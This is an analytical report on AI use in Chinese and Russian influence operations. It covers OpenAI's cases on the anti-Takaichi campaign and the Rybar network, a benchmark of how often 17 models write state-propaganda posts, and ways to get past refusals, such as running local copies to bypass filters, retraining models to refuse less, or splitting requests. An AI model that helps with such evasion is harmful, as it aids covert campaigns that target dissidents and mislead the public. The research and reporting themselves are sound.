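- **YOLOv8** comes from Ultralytics, a company founded in the United States. It finds objects in pictures and video and marks where they are. The standard version recognizes everyday things such as people and cars, and with extra training it could look for a particular flag or protest banner. It can't write or translate.

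Anyone can download these models, so "experimented" might mean anything from a trial across the province to one employee briefly trying them out. OpenAI could not confirm that any experiments took place. It noted that it had previously exposed users from China who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails, which makes the claim more plausible.

The police have reasons to prefer local models, which need no VPN and keep the work hidden from foreign companies. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that small open-weight models suit covert operators who care more about deniability and persistence than about having the best model. Yet this user gave an American company some of the unit's most revealing documents. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better reports than the models at the office, or was easier to use.

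If the claims are true, AI may have helped most with monitoring and profiling. A team has to know what a dissident posts, who their friends are and where their relatives live to harass them effectively. A model that reads thousands of posts a day could save more work than one that writes a few dozen insults. Outsiders can't test this, because reading public posts leaves no public trace.

### AI in the cartoons and false complaints

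The best public evidence that the anti-Takaichi campaign used AI is a Pixiv account that posted five cartoons, four of which the site listed as AI-generated. Pixiv asks people to label such images when they upload them, so the labels were probably added by the account holder, who had little reason to lie.

Whoever made the cartoons must have used a tool other than the three models in the monthly report, because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 produce text and YOLOv8 only recognizes what is already in a picture. OpenAI thought the tool wasn't one of its own.

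Axios reported that the campaign had likely used locally hosted Chinese models, "according to OpenAI". In its published report, OpenAI wrote only that the campaign appeared to have gone ahead without its model, though its staff may have said more at the press briefing. The cartoons show that somebody used AI, but not that the AI was Chinese or locally hosted.

The campaign's main hashtag looks more like the work of a person than an AI model. It was in awkward Japanese that nobody seems to have corrected until November, and a good language model could probably have suggested the more natural version.

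Researchers can sometimes find direct proof of AI writing in longer texts. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) used leaked prompts and repetitive wording to show that AI had produced articles for a propaganda campaign. Tweets and captions give researchers much less text to examine, and OpenAI reported no such signs in the posts against Takaichi.

The user also suggested that operators attached AI-generated "screenshots" to some of their false complaints about dissidents. If so, these were probably more effective than the cartoons, which few people saw. A fake screenshot has to fool only one moderator or automated system to get an account restricted.

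### Headlines about cyberattacks

Some technology sites wrongly reported that the user had carried out cyberattacks with ChatGPT. The title of HEAL Security's *OpenAI Confirms that Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT to Launch Cyberattacks*, a repost of a Cyber Security News story, is wrong about both the hackers and the attacks. The article describes fake accounts, smears and harassment, and reports that ChatGPT refused to help with the Takaichi plan. Its two pictures come from unrelated scam cases in the same edition. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations* makes the same mistake, saying that the account "planned and tracked covert cyberattacks".

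The likely cause is the phrase "cyber special operations", which sounds like hacking in English. The user did claim that operators had hacked dissidents' livestreams, but OpenAI gives no sign that ChatGPT helped. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI's report described no one using ChatGPT directly for offensive hacking. An OpenAI official told reporters that the company knew of no automated attacks carried out with ChatGPT, but that several investigations were still under way.

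SC Media's headline, "ChatGPT weaponized in Chinese influence campaign", is vaguer but also overstates ChatGPT's role. Bloomberg Government described that role correctly by mentioning the refusal in its headline.

### How much difference AI made

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and now a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Lyngaas that the case "clearly demonstrates" that China is using AI tools to enhance information operations. CyberScoop, more cautiously, described most of the people in OpenAI's report as still experimenting with AI and using it "in limited and targeted ways as an amplifier to existing operations".

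These views differ mainly in emphasis, since an amplifier is a kind of enhancement. Horowitz was talking about China's day-to-day surveillance as well as its propaganda, while CyberScoop was summarizing all of OpenAI's cases, including romance scams. The evidence better supports CyberScoop's view. OpenAI directly observed AI editing documents, and the cartoons are good evidence that AI made some images. The only evidence for the more ambitious uses is the user's own account, so "clearly demonstrates" is too strong for them.

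Research on other campaigns shows more clearly what AI can add. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite the articles. The researchers learned this from notes the model had left in the published text. In one note, the model had written that the article favoured Republicans and Trump "in accordance with the provided context".

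After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. It also covered a wider range of subjects, because the operators could now take a neutral article and have the model add the slant they wanted. Wack and colleagues then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. Both sets moved readers toward their arguments, with no significant difference between them. The researchers couldn't rule out that something else at the site, such as the number of staff, had changed at the same time.

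AI therefore seems to have let DC Weekly publish more propaganda of about the same quality. The user's unit would have gained little from a similar increase on Western platforms, where fewer than 150 of its 50,000 posts did well. With 2.4 times as many posts and the same success rate, it would have had fewer than 360 successful ones. Extra posts are more useful for flooding a hashtag or burying a critic's posts, because those tactics depend on quantity.

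Other experiments show that AI propaganda can persuade people who read it. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which 43.5% of participants agreed with a claim after reading propaganda by GPT-3, compared with 24.4% of a control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that extra training can make open-source models, even a small version of Meta's Llama, substantially more persuasive. That study was about conversations, so it is more relevant to an operator who chats privately with a target than to one who posts memes.

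The researchers in these experiments made sure people saw the material, but hardly anyone watched the anti-Takaichi videos. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and there is little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or unusually effective outside the laboratory. OpenAI's comparison of six Fish Food tweets from a single ChatGPT batch also suggests that an account's following matters more than whether AI wrote the post.

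AI might help more with two old weaknesses of Chinese campaigns, poor language and obvious repetition. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants. They found that AI was less useful for deception than for working across languages and formats and avoiding detection. To avoid detection, a campaign can have a model reword the same message many times so that it seems to come from many people. A model could easily have varied the identical comments that Meta found on hundreds of Spamouflage accounts.

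The posts that OpenAI found show little sign that AI improved the anti-Takaichi operators' work. The operators reused the same memes, uploaded one video three times and gave a post for Japanese readers a Chinese title.

### What the refusal achieved

ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign against Takaichi, but it may have slightly lowered the campaign's quality. With ChatGPT's help, the operators might have used natural Japanese from the start, and investigators would have lost a clue to their origin.

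The user exposed the campaign by coming back to ChatGPT to edit a status report that contained a searchable hashtag. ChatGPT's earlier refusal to help with the plan didn't expose it. If ChatGPT had helped, OpenAI would still have had the plan on its servers, along with the model's advice. If ChatGPT had also refused to edit the report, the user might have taken the paperwork to a local model, and OpenAI might never have seen the hashtag.

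This argument for leniency is awkward because it means helping the police write up their harassment of dissidents in order to learn about it. Leniency also helps only if someone at the company notices the activity, whereas a refusal works even on accounts that nobody is watching.

One case also can't show how often refusals succeed. Someone who gives up after a refusal leaves no campaign to find, so OpenAI's published cases will tend to involve people who carried on.

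### How other models respond

The user could easily have found a model that was more likely to comply. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write social media posts promoting claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. It counted a model as complying if its post kept the harmful claim intact or made it worse. The table gives July 2026 results for some of the models. The study itself doesn't sort them into open and closed.

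| Model | Weights | Share of requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 9.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | Closed | 44.5–53.6% |
| DeepSeek V4, two versions | Open | 61.7–66.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 63.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 78.3% |
| Ministral, three versions | Open | 87.9–90.7% |

Open-weight models generally complied more often than closed ones, but the developer seems to matter at least as much as whether the weights are open. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused more often than OpenAI's models, and Google's closed Gemini complied about as often as DeepSeek. The three Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, often invented details that made the claims more harmful.

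Quelle and colleagues accessed the models through an online service, so the results may understate what people can do with local copies. For example, Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of 200 requests about accurate claims critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer. Someone who runs the model on their own computer avoids that filter and can also retrain the model to refuse less. The researchers tested only in English and think models would comply more often in other languages.

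Political censorship accounts for some of the Chinese models' refusals. One version of DeepSeek V4 wrote posts for 96% of harmless political claims but only 18% of accurate claims that criticized China. These refusals would hardly affect a police unit that wanted to praise the CCP. They could hinder the unit if the model refused equally often to summarize what dissidents write, but the study didn't test that.

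OpenAI's own models fulfilled about half of the researchers' requests. The Takaichi refusal is not directly comparable, because the user openly proposed fake accounts and fake foreign residents, whereas the researchers never told the models that a claim came from a state campaign. GPT-5.6 is also newer than any model the user could have had in October 2025. Since refusals work best against people who explain what they are doing, a more careful user might have got quite far by asking for one angry post about beef tariffs at a time.

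Open-weight models are also not far behind closed models in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared them with the best closed models available to the public by looking up when a closed model had first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, put the average gap at four months in early 2026.

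The gap matters even less for propaganda than these figures suggest. GPT-3, which dates from 2020, was good enough to persuade readers in the 2024 experiment and to rewrite articles for DC Weekly. Any of the language models the user named could write a plausible complaint about the cost of living, and no company can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

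## Operation Fish Food and Russia's Rybar network

The operators in Operation Fish Food, a Russian case in the same February edition, had an audience, whereas the new accounts that attacked Takaichi had almost no readers. OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-war Russian media network whose main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers. "Rybar" is Russian for "fisherman", and OpenAI chose the name Fish Food because the accounts fed the network with content.

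### Who runs Rybar

Rybar's founder, Mikhail Zvinchuk, used to work in the press service of Russia's Defence Ministry, according to The Insider's *Montenegro to deport Russian pro-Kremlin war blogger and founder of Rybar* (2026). Threatologist's *Token measures against Russian propaganda* describes him as an Arabic-speaking former translator who built up the channel with another former translator, Denis Shchukin. By November 2022 they had a staff of ten. *IStories Reveal the Wife of Popular Pro-War Telegram Channel Rybar’s Founder* (Katin, 2024) identified Zvinchuk's wife Valeria, an artist from St Petersburg, as a co-owner.

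The Insider notes that Rybar calls itself a "military analysis center". Fortune (2024) reported that Rybar's channel is popular with Russian hardliners who support the war in Ukraine, so many of its subscribers presumably already agree with it.

American and British officials accuse Rybar of working for the Russian state. The US State Department said that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late owner of the Wagner mercenary company, once funded Rybar and that the defence corporation Rostec now does (Kutielieva, 2024, *US offers up to US$10 million for data on Russia's Rybar project*). The UK government says that Russia's Presidential Administration partly coordinates Rybar and that Rybar hides its connections to the state. If so, Rybar combines open and covert propaganda in an unusual way, because its readers know which side it supports but not who funds it.

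Zvinchuk has been under EU sanctions since June 2023. In October 2024, the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about the people behind Rybar. It accused them of using an X channel called TEXASvsUSA to stir up division before the presidential election. Zvinchuk denied trying to influence the vote, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Britain sanctioned Zvinchuk and his company, Rybar LLC, in December 2025. Yvette Cooper, the foreign secretary, said Rybar's channel and its affiliates in 28 languages reached millions of people, according to Firstpost's *UK sanctions Russian and Chinese entities over disinformation, cyber threats* (2025).

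### What the banned accounts did

The users mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English and Spanish. The text typically praised Russia and its allies, criticized Ukraine and accused Western countries of interfering abroad. Some of it appeared under Rybar's name on its Telegram channel, its website and an English-language X account. A Spanish website published another piece with a Rybar infographic. One user also made promotional videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

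The main user also generated batches of short comments in English, many of which OpenAI found word for word on X and Telegram. The accounts that posted them declared no tie to Rybar and seemed to come from different parts of the world. In one set of four Telegram posts, the second quoted the first and the fourth quoted the third. All four texts matched a single ChatGPT batch, so the quotes were not independent agreement between channels.

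OpenAI couldn't confirm how the comments got from ChatGPT to these accounts. Rybar's staff might run the accounts themselves or send text to other people who post it, perhaps for money. The accounts seem to have posted material that ChatGPT didn't write, so they probably didn't depend on this one user.

The Insider wrote that Rybar's own team had used ChatGPT as a content farm. OpenAI, less specifically, linked the accounts to the Rybar network and said at least some of them probably originated in Russia, which leaves open whether the users were employees, freelancers or a contractor.

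### Promotion for REST Media

The main user occasionally wrote promotional material for REST Media, a news outlet that open-source researchers had already linked to Rybar. In August 2025, this user gave ChatGPT a REST article that accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova, and asked for comments about it. Three Telegram channels then posted three of the comments, each with a link to the article.

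These channels were part of the set that had posted the user's other comments. The case adds to the researchers' findings because one person was writing for Rybar, for REST and for channels that claimed no connection with either. This doesn't establish who owns REST, since a freelancer could have had two clients.

### Seven tweets from one prompt

At least once, the main user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account, and published the figures for the most and least successful.

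| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| Account's followers on 26 January 2026 | Over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views per follower | About 0.25 | About 0.07 |

The larger account had roughly 725 times as many followers, and its tweet drew more than 2,600 times as many views. Audience size explains much of the gap, but the larger account also drew between three and four times as many views per follower. Other users may have reposted its tweet, X may have recommended it to people who didn't follow the account, or the tweet may have been better.

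OpenAI concluded that follower counts were more likely than AI authorship to have determined how many views the tweets got. The comparison supports the claim about followers much better than the claim about AI. ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so its involvement can't explain why one did better than another, and the tweets can't show whether AI text does better or worse than text by a person. They do show that AI text can reach a large audience when a large account posts it, and that using AI didn't get a large audience for a tweet from a small account.

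A fairer test would compare AI-written and human-written tweets from the same account. The accounts' other posts might allow this, although a different AI model could have written some of them.

Even the conclusion about followers rests on little data. OpenAI's text doesn't give the views and follower counts of the other four accounts, which would show whether views rose steadily with audience size. The tweets had different content and may have been posted at different times. OpenAI counted followers in January 2026 but doesn't say when the tweets were posted. This matters because a popular tweet can attract followers, though it is very unlikely to attract 600,000. An experiment could separate these effects by assigning many tweets to accounts at random.

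X reports how many times the tweet was viewed, not how many people saw it. Even if every view came from a different follower, about three-quarters of the larger account's followers never saw the tweet. Nobody measured whether it changed the minds of the people who saw it.

Still, the result is what one would expect. In May 2024, Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said that AI could increase the volume of propaganda and improve translations but did not solve the problem of distribution. Michigan Public quoted him as saying that without a credible way to put content in front of people, "you're going to struggle getting it across". OpenAI, his employer, chose the seven tweets as an example, and they illustrate a view he already held.

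### Proposals for covert campaigns in Africa

The main user also asked ChatGPT for help with business proposals for political work in Africa. OpenAI describes several:

- A list of services that Rybar could offer unnamed clients, which the user wanted in English. They included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify the content.
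- A proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team on the ground, which would build a network of local agents and organize large events.
- An information campaign about the Democratic Republic of Congo.
- Options for a campaign in Madagascar, including the idea of inflaming protests.

The user also asked about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI doesn't say which project this was, who the client might have been or whether anyone paid. It also doesn't say whether ChatGPT refused any of these requests.

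The list of services included amplifiers, which may explain the unbranded accounts that posted comments written by ChatGPT. If Rybar was offering clients a network of amplifiers, it may already have had one. The user could also have been exaggerating to win business.

OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals. Perhaps nobody bought them, but a local agent who recruits people quietly would also leave little for OpenAI to find through open sources. The proposals are weaker evidence of real operations than the Chinese user's status reports, because they describe what the seller could do rather than what somebody has supposedly done. Both may exaggerate to impress the reader.

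In the No Bell case, also in the February report, a user probably based in Russia wrote long propaganda articles that appeared on African news websites, many under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university library or the national research database. It found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he existed. OpenAI doesn't connect this case to Rybar.

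### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale for Brookings in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. It ranks a campaign by how far its material spreads from where the operators first post it.

| Category | How far the campaign has spread | OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Tech and Tariffs |
| 2 | Several platforms without reaching real communities, or several communities on one platform | The Spamouflage activity of 2024 |
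| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Fish Food, at the top end |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Trolling Stone and No Bell, both at the low end |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | None of these cases |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or a call for violence | None of these cases |

OpenAI put Fish Food at the top of Category 3 because its content had spread widely across social media. It didn't rate the operation Category 4 because investigators didn't see any mainstream news outlet amplify the content.

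The scale ranks the Trolling Stone case above a network with well over a million subscribers, even though the case's Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers and fewer than ten reactions per post. It ranks higher because regional news outlets in Argentina apparently published some of the campaign's articles. The scale measures the kinds of barrier a campaign has crossed, not how many people read or believed its material, so getting onto a small news site counts as a bigger step than reaching a huge Telegram channel's subscribers.

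The Chinese case received no rating. On their own, the posts against Takaichi would probably belong in Category 2, because they appeared on several platforms and hardly anyone saw them.

### An established brand and new accounts

Rybar had spent years building an audience under one name, whereas the accounts that attacked Takaichi were mostly new and, according to the user, often short-lived. Even the least-viewed Fish Food tweet drew more views than any of the three YouTube uploads in the Chinese campaign, though fewer than the most popular meme on Pixiv.

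The operators' use of ChatGPT fits this difference. Operators with daily readers need a steady supply of posts and translations, so a content farm is useful to them. The Chinese user, whose unit had few readers, mostly wanted help with paperwork.

Rybar's brand also has drawbacks. Governments can sanction a company with a name and a director, and readers outside Russia may distrust anything with Rybar's logo on it. This is probably why the operators also wanted comments from accounts with no visible connection to Rybar. The Chinese operators were harder to name and punish, and they could easily replace a lost account, but each new account started without followers.

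Rybar wants many people to read its version of the news, while much of the Chinese work targeted particular critics. To copy Rybar, a Chinese police unit would have to spend years running channels that people chose to follow, and those readers might want something its superiors had not approved.

### Rybar after the ban

The ban did not visibly reduce Rybar's audience. Its main channel had 1.3 million subscribers in October 2024, when the United States offered its reward, and more than 1.5 million two years later. These figures come from different outlets and may include fake or inactive accounts.

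In July 2026, Britain sanctioned ten people linked to Rybar and accused the company of interfering in elections in Moldova and Armenia, according to *Russian war blogger expelled from Montenegro*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The sanctioned staff included the head of Rybar's content team and an administrator of its linked Telegram networks, The Insider reported.

In September, Czech journalists from Seznam Zprávy lured two Russians, Vitaly Chashchukhin and Igor Dolmatov, to a meeting in Prague and secretly recorded them discussing their work for Rybar. Czech police questioned the two men and ordered them to leave the country within three days.

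Police in Montenegro detained Zvinchuk on 9 October in Risan, a town on the Bay of Kotor. Both The Insider and Meduza's *Montenegro expels founder of Russian pro-war Telegram channel Rybar* (2026) report that the authorities expelled five people: Zvinchuk, his wife and three employees. Based on a police statement, Reuters reported four. The police took cameras, a drone and phones, and cited national security.

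Rybar replied that the group had entered legally and planned to film at a monastery. Zvinchuk had boasted about getting in despite his travel ban, and suggested that a border guard had forgotten to check the database. The group had come from Bosnia and Herzegovina, which held elections while they were there. Neither the timing of the trip nor the expulsion shows that they interfered in anything. Moscow regularly denies running disinformation campaigns.

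### OpenAI's later Russian cases

On 25 August 2026, OpenAI reported on a Russian campaign that used the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel, as a front. Users in Russia had asked ChatGPT for social media posts promoting the institute, which published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One article, about migration, named an Australian professor of food science as its author.

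The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* provides some outside confirmation. The institute listed at least three current or former council experts as affiliates, and none of them had heard of the institute.

The operators told ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian had written the posts, but an article about Germany on the website mentioned a "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" is Russian for "traffic light", the German nickname for that combination of parties. The social media posts drew few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category 3. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators.

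The October case also involved a fake institution. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), Russian operators ran a Social Research Center that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local people who apparently did honest research and didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

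OpenAI found signs of a connection to Politology, also known as La Compania, which others have described as a successor to Prigozhin's influence operations. According to the State Department, Prigozhin had also funded Rybar, but OpenAI did not link the October campaign to Rybar. The local researchers are also relevant to Rybar's African proposals, because if people can work for a Russian operation without knowing it, investigators who search public posts could easily miss a network of local agents.

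## How governments, targets and critics responded

In the Rybar case, governments could sanction a company and named staff. In the Chinese case, OpenAI withheld the user's name, police force and province, and governments mostly issued only short statements. Some of those statements are known only from second-hand press accounts, so their exact content is hard to establish.

### China's denials

China's Foreign Ministry responded the day after OpenAI published the report. At a regular news conference on Thursday, 26 February, spokesperson Mao Ning said she was not familiar with the matter and did "not see any basis for this accusation", Bloomberg Government reported. At another press conference on Friday, she rejected the allegations as completely groundless, according to Jiji Press.

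The Friday reply sounds firmer, but Jiji paraphrased it, so the wording may be the agency's. Jiji may also have misdated the Thursday reply, as it did the release of OpenAI's report.

The ministry's English transcripts don't settle this. Neither *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* (2026) nor *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 27, 2026* (2026) includes a question about OpenAI, though the Chinese transcripts may be fuller. The ministry doesn't omit every awkward question from a Western news agency, since the February 27 transcript includes one from Bloomberg about Pentagon spending on surveillance of Chinese forces.

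In the replies that Bloomberg and Jiji reported, Mao did not address whether the user worked with the police or whether the provincial teams existed. She may not have known, since the Foreign Ministry doesn't run the police. The Ministry of Public Security would be more likely to know, but neither news agency reported a comment from it. The denials are weak evidence because China would probably have denied the accusation whether or not it was true.

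CNN asked the Chinese embassy in Washington about the report, but Lyngaas' story doesn't include an answer. The embassy did reject related findings about fake accounts from the think tank FDD, and a spokesperson said China opposes the use of such accounts to manipulate public opinion, according to Khabarhub's *Digital shadows over Tokyo* (2026). In June, the embassy told Reuters that it hadn't read OpenAI's latest report but opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China", according to Wolens' PC Gamer article *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026).

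### Japan's warning about foreign influence

Japan responded through Minoru Kihara, its chief cabinet secretary and main government spokesperson. The Washington Examiner's *China’s all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances* (2026) quotes him as saying on 27 February that the "situation threatens the very foundations of democracy". Khabarhub, a Nepali news site, reports that Kihara called foreign influence operations a "national security threat" that could undermine free elections and a free press, but it dates the remark to 27 January, almost a month before OpenAI published anything about the case.

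The January date is probably a mistake for February. *Press Conferences by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026) lists Kihara as the speaker at both briefings on 27 February, while a deputy gave both the day before. Kihara could therefore have made the remarks that Friday, but the list doesn't include their wording.

The quotations may not be exact, since both articles contain other mistakes. Khabarhub reports that Takaichi was still a contender to lead the LDP when the user made the request, but she had already won. The Examiner implies that operators flooded politicians' offices with emails from fake foreign residents, but OpenAI described those emails only as part of the user's proposal.

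Neither article quotes Kihara as blaming China or endorsing OpenAI's findings. Japanese officials were much blunter that week when China restricted exports of goods with military uses to 40 Japanese entities. Kei Sato, a deputy chief cabinet secretary, called the restrictions "completely unacceptable and deeply regrettable", the Washington Examiner reported. China had imposed them openly, so Japan did not have to work out who was responsible.

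Kihara's caution would also fit how Takaichi's government was dealing with Beijing. The Examiner describes a policy of ignoring hostile statements where possible and otherwise answering them drily. For example, when Beijing warned Chinese travellers of a surge in arrests of Chinese nationals in Japan, Japan's police agency replied with a three-line data sheet that showed no such increase.

A spokesperson for Takaichi's office said the authorities knew of suspicious social media activity with foreign links around Japan's elections and considered it a serious security issue, according to Khabarhub. The spokesperson was apparently responding to the wider research on accounts active around the February election, not to the user's plan from October.

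On the Friday of Kihara's briefings, the LDP approved plans for a stronger intelligence bureau and a compulsory register of agents of foreign governments. The Examiner links these plans to Chinese threats in general. OpenAI's report probably did not prompt them, since the party would have had only two days to draft them, but it may have given their supporters a useful example.

A register would do little about anonymous accounts run from China, because their operators would not sign up. It might matter more to people inside Japan. The user claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. Depending on how the law defined an agent, an influencer who knowingly accepted money from Chinese police might have to register or break the law.

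### Congress, US agencies and the OECD

Members of the U.S. House Select Committee on the CCP posted on X that they were reviewing OpenAI's findings and promised to continue investigating threats to dissidents and American institutions, according to NTD.

The committee doesn't seem to have followed this with a formal announcement. None of its press releases from 23 February to 10 March is about OpenAI's report (House Select Committee on China, 2026). They cover other subjects, including Chinese space infrastructure in Latin America and Futurewei, a company the committee describes as a front for Huawei. In a 5 March release, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and the chairmen of two other committees urged the State Department to classify the Chinese Students and Scholars Association, a student group with chapters in the United States, as a Chinese foreign mission. Its chapters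 would then have to give notice of meetings with local governments and universities. The request concerns Beijing's influence abroad, but the release doesn't connect it with OpenAI's findings.

Moolenaar issued a statement on 10 June about OpenAI's June report, not its February one. IANS's *China using ChatGPT to target US AI debate* (2026) quotes his promise to keep investigating Chinese influence on the debate over data centres, the subject of one of the two campaigns in the June report. As IANS quotes it, the statement doesn't mention dissidents or Takaichi. Moolenaar may have said more in June because data centres were a live political issue in the United States, whereas the February case mainly concerned exiles and a foreign leader.

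Neither CNN nor NTD quotes the State Department, the FBI or the immigration agencies whose officials Chinese operators allegedly impersonated. The agencies may have looked into the campaign without announcing it.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, lists the case in its database of AI incidents. The entry, *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns*, carries a notice that it should not be treated as the organization's view, and its summary is labeled as AI-generated. The summary describes the false death notices and the impersonation of US officials as "AI-enabled", although OpenAI did not report that AI had any part in either. The entry also counts money lost to dating scams among the harms, but those losses belong to a separate case in OpenAI's February report.

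### Teacher Li and the other targets

The most detailed response from a target was *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published on a website that appears to belong to Teacher Li's team. It says OpenAI's findings confirm what dissidents abroad had experienced for years, and that the people responsible were not "an ordinary hacker group or spontaneous online mob".

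People who have been harassed this way may recognize tactics that mean little to an outsider, so the statement is worth taking seriously. Li also had reason to suspect the police long before OpenAI published its report, because officers had visited his parents and questioned his followers. But his experience is better evidence that the harassment happened than that the user's colleagues carried it out.

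The statement also goes further than OpenAI did. It says the CCP has been using AI for "cyberattacks and online harassment", and presents this as what dissidents had endured for years. OpenAI had no evidence that AI was behind the early abuse of Li, which began in 2022. The statement also says the user's report "documented" the scale of the operation, including the 300 operators and thousands of fake accounts, but OpenAI reported those numbers as the user's claims.

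Safeguard Defenders does not appear to have published a response, though the user had named it as a target. CNN and NTD quote none of the dissidents in the case study. Some may have wanted to avoid more attention, particularly if they had relatives in China.

OpenAI's case study doesn't mention contacting any of the targets before publication, though the company may have done so privately. Their testimony could have filled some gaps in OpenAI's evidence. Hui Bo, for example, might know whether X gave a reason for restricting the account.

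### OpenAI's interest in the story

OpenAI competes with the Chinese companies whose models appear in the user's status reports. According to OpenAI, the police used DeepSeek and Qwen for surveillance and propaganda, while ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign. A government official could easily conclude that Chinese models are dangerous and American ones are safe, which would help OpenAI's business.

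OpenAI encouraged this conclusion in its newsletter. In an issue labelled "AI for DC", Sasha Baker argued that the advantage in AI would go partly to "whoever sets the defaults", meaning the norms and safeguards that govern its use. The issue also cited OpenAI's own polling, in which four in five Americans considered AI a top national security matter, and promoted a national AI education strategy to "secure America's continued leadership on innovation".

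The report also came at a convenient time for OpenAI. Lyngaas noted that the Pentagon was threatening that week to end a contract with OpenAI's rival Anthropic unless Anthropic removed safeguards from its model. Bloomberg Government pointed out that Anthropic had also just loosened one of its main safety commitments. Catching someone linked to the Chinese police would make OpenAI look responsible and useful to national security. But OpenAI had been publishing such reports for two years, and there is no evidence that it chose the date for this reason.

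By June, OpenAI's language had become more openly political. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", a play on the CCP's slogan "socialism with Chinese characteristics", and its page on the report described the company's mission as building "democratic AI". FOX 5 NY's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* quotes a remark that it was "ironic" that the operators used American AI instead of Chinese models.

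OpenAI also had a more direct stake in the June cases. One campaign attacked the data centres that AI companies depend on, and OpenAI reported that a network on X had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Wolens argued that American politicians who favour data centres were already blaming foreign interference for opposition to AI, and that reports like OpenAI's would reinforce this claim whatever they concluded. Moolenaar's statement shows how hard it is to separate genuine opposition from foreign interference. He acknowledged "legitimate questions about data centers" while accusing the CCP of exploiting the debate.

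Wolens was writing about the June report, and the February case had no comparable link to OpenAI's building plans. But part of the argument still applies, since a report can make a threat seem large even when it finds that the campaign had almost no audience. Readers may remember the plot but not the view counts.

OpenAI decides which accounts to expose and which details to release, so it could leave a misleading impression using only true stories. For example, it might publish cases about US rivals and withhold similar ones about US allies. Its record doesn't quite fit that pattern, because in 2025 it exposed a marketing company that promoted the president of the Philippines, a US ally, but readers can't see the cases it chose not to publish.

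Chinese officials said they were unfamiliar with the report. Their reported comments did not mention OpenAI's commercial interests, which would have been a stronger objection.

### What outsiders can check

Much of the online evidence, however, doesn't depend on OpenAI's word. OpenAI published the anti-Takaichi hashtag, so anyone could search for it. It also named the free tool that showed when the Bluesky impostors had opened their accounts, and linked to Voice of America's article about the false reports of Jie Lijian's death. Outside researchers also found separate groups of accounts attacking Takaichi, including one that BusinessWorld described.

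Such checks become harder with time because platforms remove fake accounts and operators delete old posts. Someone who looks now may find less than OpenAI did in November 2025. OpenAI's screenshots preserve only the examples its investigators chose to capture.

OpenAI also included facts that don't help its image, which suggests that its investigators were not simply writing advertising for the company. It disclosed that ChatGPT's refusal had not stopped the campaign and that the user had later returned for help with a report on it. It included the anti-Takaichi posts' tiny view counts, which make the campaign look much less threatening.

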